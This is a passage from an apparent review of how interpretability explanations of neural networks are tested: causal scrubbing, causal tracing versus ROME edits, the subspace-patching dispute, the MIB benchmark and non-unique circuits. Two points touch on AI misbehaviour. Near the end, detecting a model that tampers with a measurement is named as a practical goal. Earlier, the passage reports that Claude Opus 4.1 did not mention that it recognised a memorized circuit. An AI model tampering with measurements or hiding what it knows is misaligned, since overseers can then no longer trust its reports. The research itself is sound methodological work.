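If A also depends on the third number, step 2 will cause errors over many repetitions. Ablating C would not reveal this mistake. Causal scrubbing therefore guards against explanations that name the right parts but misdescribe the information they use. The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

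score = (scrubbed loss − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing)

With a normal loss of 0.5, a loss from guessing of 4.5 and a scrubbed loss of 1.5, the score is (−3)/(−4) = 75%.

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to induction heads and found that the simple account of them was incomplete even in a two-layer model. That account scored only 35%. A revised account, which let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added some other routes for information, scored 86%.

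Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also score an incomplete explanation too highly. For example, an explanation of the IOI task that leaves out the negative name movers may score too well, because scrubbing reduces how much they suppress the right answer.

Causal scrubbing did not become standard. Yao and Prakash describe a 2024 study that used it on a transformer trained to find paths through trees, and one researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition held up well when tested this way. But *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey, found that most studies evaluated their results ad hoc.

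Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both "Causal Scrubbing" and the IOI paper, later said that uptake was low because the method is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and few researchers in the field focus on checking whether their explanations are faithful. He thought the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive, and he called Redwood's own results on IOI mediocre. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method, partly because of these results.

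### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Another common check was to change a model at the place where an analysis had located something. In 2022 Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing. In one example, they gave a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

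On average, the early and middle MLP layers mattered most. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one of these layers. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with editing success for each of 652 facts known to the language model GPT-J. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. If an edit works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, edits to layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing locates there. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

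ROME's average scores were above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, so ROME's high scores cannot be the only reason tracing explained so little.

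They concluded that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it, so a successful edit is not evidence of where the fact was stored. They list about a dozen earlier studies that had used successful edits to support a location. This problem affects the Othello edits less, because Li and colleagues used them to show that the network uses its representation of the board, not that the representation is stored in a particular layer.

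### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed a mechanism for such misleading successes in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Patching along a direction can activate a normally unused pathway by using a difference that has no effect on the output, as in the three-number example at the beginning.

They looked for this in the IOI task using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has a desired effect. Here, the effect was to make GPT-2 small treat the two names as if they had swapped places. They trained one direction in layer 8's MLP neurons, which the published circuit leaves out, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each patch without the part of the direction that later components cannot read, which for the residual stream meant the part that the name movers cannot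 read.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: direction without the unreadable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: direction without the unreadable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

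A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, the trained direction seems to matter, but replacing the whole layer does not hurt performance, even though the layer includes that direction. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

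The same mechanism may explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits with changes along a single direction, and these changes had almost no effect without the unreadable part. Such an edit could work in many MLP layers, whether or not they store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, a group that includes the developers of DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that DAS had found nothing in the MLP layer, because patching there reversed only 4.2% of answers. They also distrusted the logit difference, since a patch can halve it without changing the answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so three components with an effect of nearly 50% each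 would together reverse the answer.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the test can reject a genuine direction. They used a toy network from the original paper that copies its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), and output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The third unit carries the signal. Patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of this direction that has no effect on the output, the same patch raised the output only to 1.8, so the direction seemed to fail.

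However, removing that part also shortens the direction, and Makelov and colleagues restore its length before patching. The patch then gives 5 again, so the direction passes. Wu and colleagues say the rescaling would strengthen their objection, but this calculation contradicts that. The example doesn't show that the test is sound either, because the output is a single number, so the sum of the first two units, a direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, would also pass.

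The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues also found a direction for the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, and almost no sign of one in the MLP layers. Researchers can guard against mistaking an unused pathway for one the model uses by comparing a patch along a direction with a patch of the whole component. The residual stream is a safer place to patch because all the information later components get from that position passes through it, and the Othello edits were made there. This comparison had not become routine by 2026, when *Position* still asked researchers to state their assumptions about unused pathways.

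### A benchmark and explanations that tie

From 2024 on, researchers also examined the tests themselves. Miller and colleagues showed that circuit scores depend on the ablation method, and Shi and colleagues introduced statistical tests for circuits. He and colleagues calculated how many trials a claim needs, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits reproduce a model's errors.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, appeared in 2025 and provided the benchmark that some researchers had wanted in 2020. It applies the same tests to every method, on four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other, methods for finding a particular variable inside a model. In the second part, DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB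 for a shared competition the same year. A common benchmark guards against authors choosing the test that suits their method, but MIB ranks methods and cannot verify a researcher's claim about a particular circuit.

More than one explanation of a network may get a perfect score on the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network.

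The toy network from the patching dispute shows how this can happen. Its output can also be written as:

output = (first + second) − (first − second) + third = x − x + x

In the original description of the toy network, one unit copies the input and the others do nothing, while in the alternative description, three signals carry the input and two of them cancel. Both descriptions are correct for every input. Under the alternative, patching the sum of the first two units, the supposedly illusory direction, replaces the first signal with a new value, which becomes the output. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but argue that in a real model, such a rewriting would have to mix activations from different components.

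This result means that passing a test does not show that an explanation is the right one. Researchers can address this by looking for rival explanations and an experiment that distinguishes between them, as Stander and colleagues did for group multiplication when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value. In most of the landmark studies, researchers tested only their own explanation.

### Published circuits in training data

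Another accepted test was to check a new method against a published circuit. Haklay and colleagues show that this test can fail when the method relies on a language model, because the model may have memorized the circuit. Their system's descriptions of components in six published circuits seemed competitive with those of human experts. However, Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the system, had memorized the IOI circuit, and GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of having memorized it.

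Claude's memory of the original paper was easy to overlook because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and made mistakes in its answers. For a different circuit, which it did not claim to know, it guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

When the group scrambled some of the experimental results, accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. The stable scores at lower levels could mean either that Claude remembered the circuit or that it could still detect the pattern despite the scrambling, so the test does not establish how much this memory helped.

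As a proof of concept, Haklay and colleagues proposed an alternative test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On IOI, the experts' groups scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that the description of their job is correct. Memorization of published answers is not a problem for search algorithms such as ACDC, which are not trained on text.

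### The case against strict tests

One early reader of "Causal Scrubbing" liked the idea but worried that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". The way errors accumulate supports this worry. If 20 successive replacements each preserved 98% of performance, only 67% would remain. Redwood's test of its most detailed explanation of a small parenthesis-checking model combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, and the explanation scored 72%. Redwood also acknowledged that its method is inconsistent because it permits only swaps that the explanation treats as exactly equivalent, but in practice accepts explanations with imperfect scores.

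Explanations that fail strict tests can still be useful. The IOI circuit is incomplete, but Merullo and colleagues used what they learned from it to correct most of GPT-2 medium's errors on a different task. Hase and colleagues similarly defend causal tracing because it drew attention to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better than at other words, even though tracing cannot be used to choose which layer to edit.

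But a low score does not show whether an explanation is of this useful kind. A few months after "Causal Scrubbing" was published, one co-author wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the scores. The co-author would have accepted an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but thought that explanations with scores such as 20% or 50% could plausibly be either good enough for safety work or practically useless.

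Shlegeris now recommends judging work on a model's internals by how much it helps with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that the field already tended to ask whether methods were useful instead of whether their claims were true. A method can be useful without showing that the claims behind it are true. ROME, for example, edits facts successfully even in layers where tracing does not find them.
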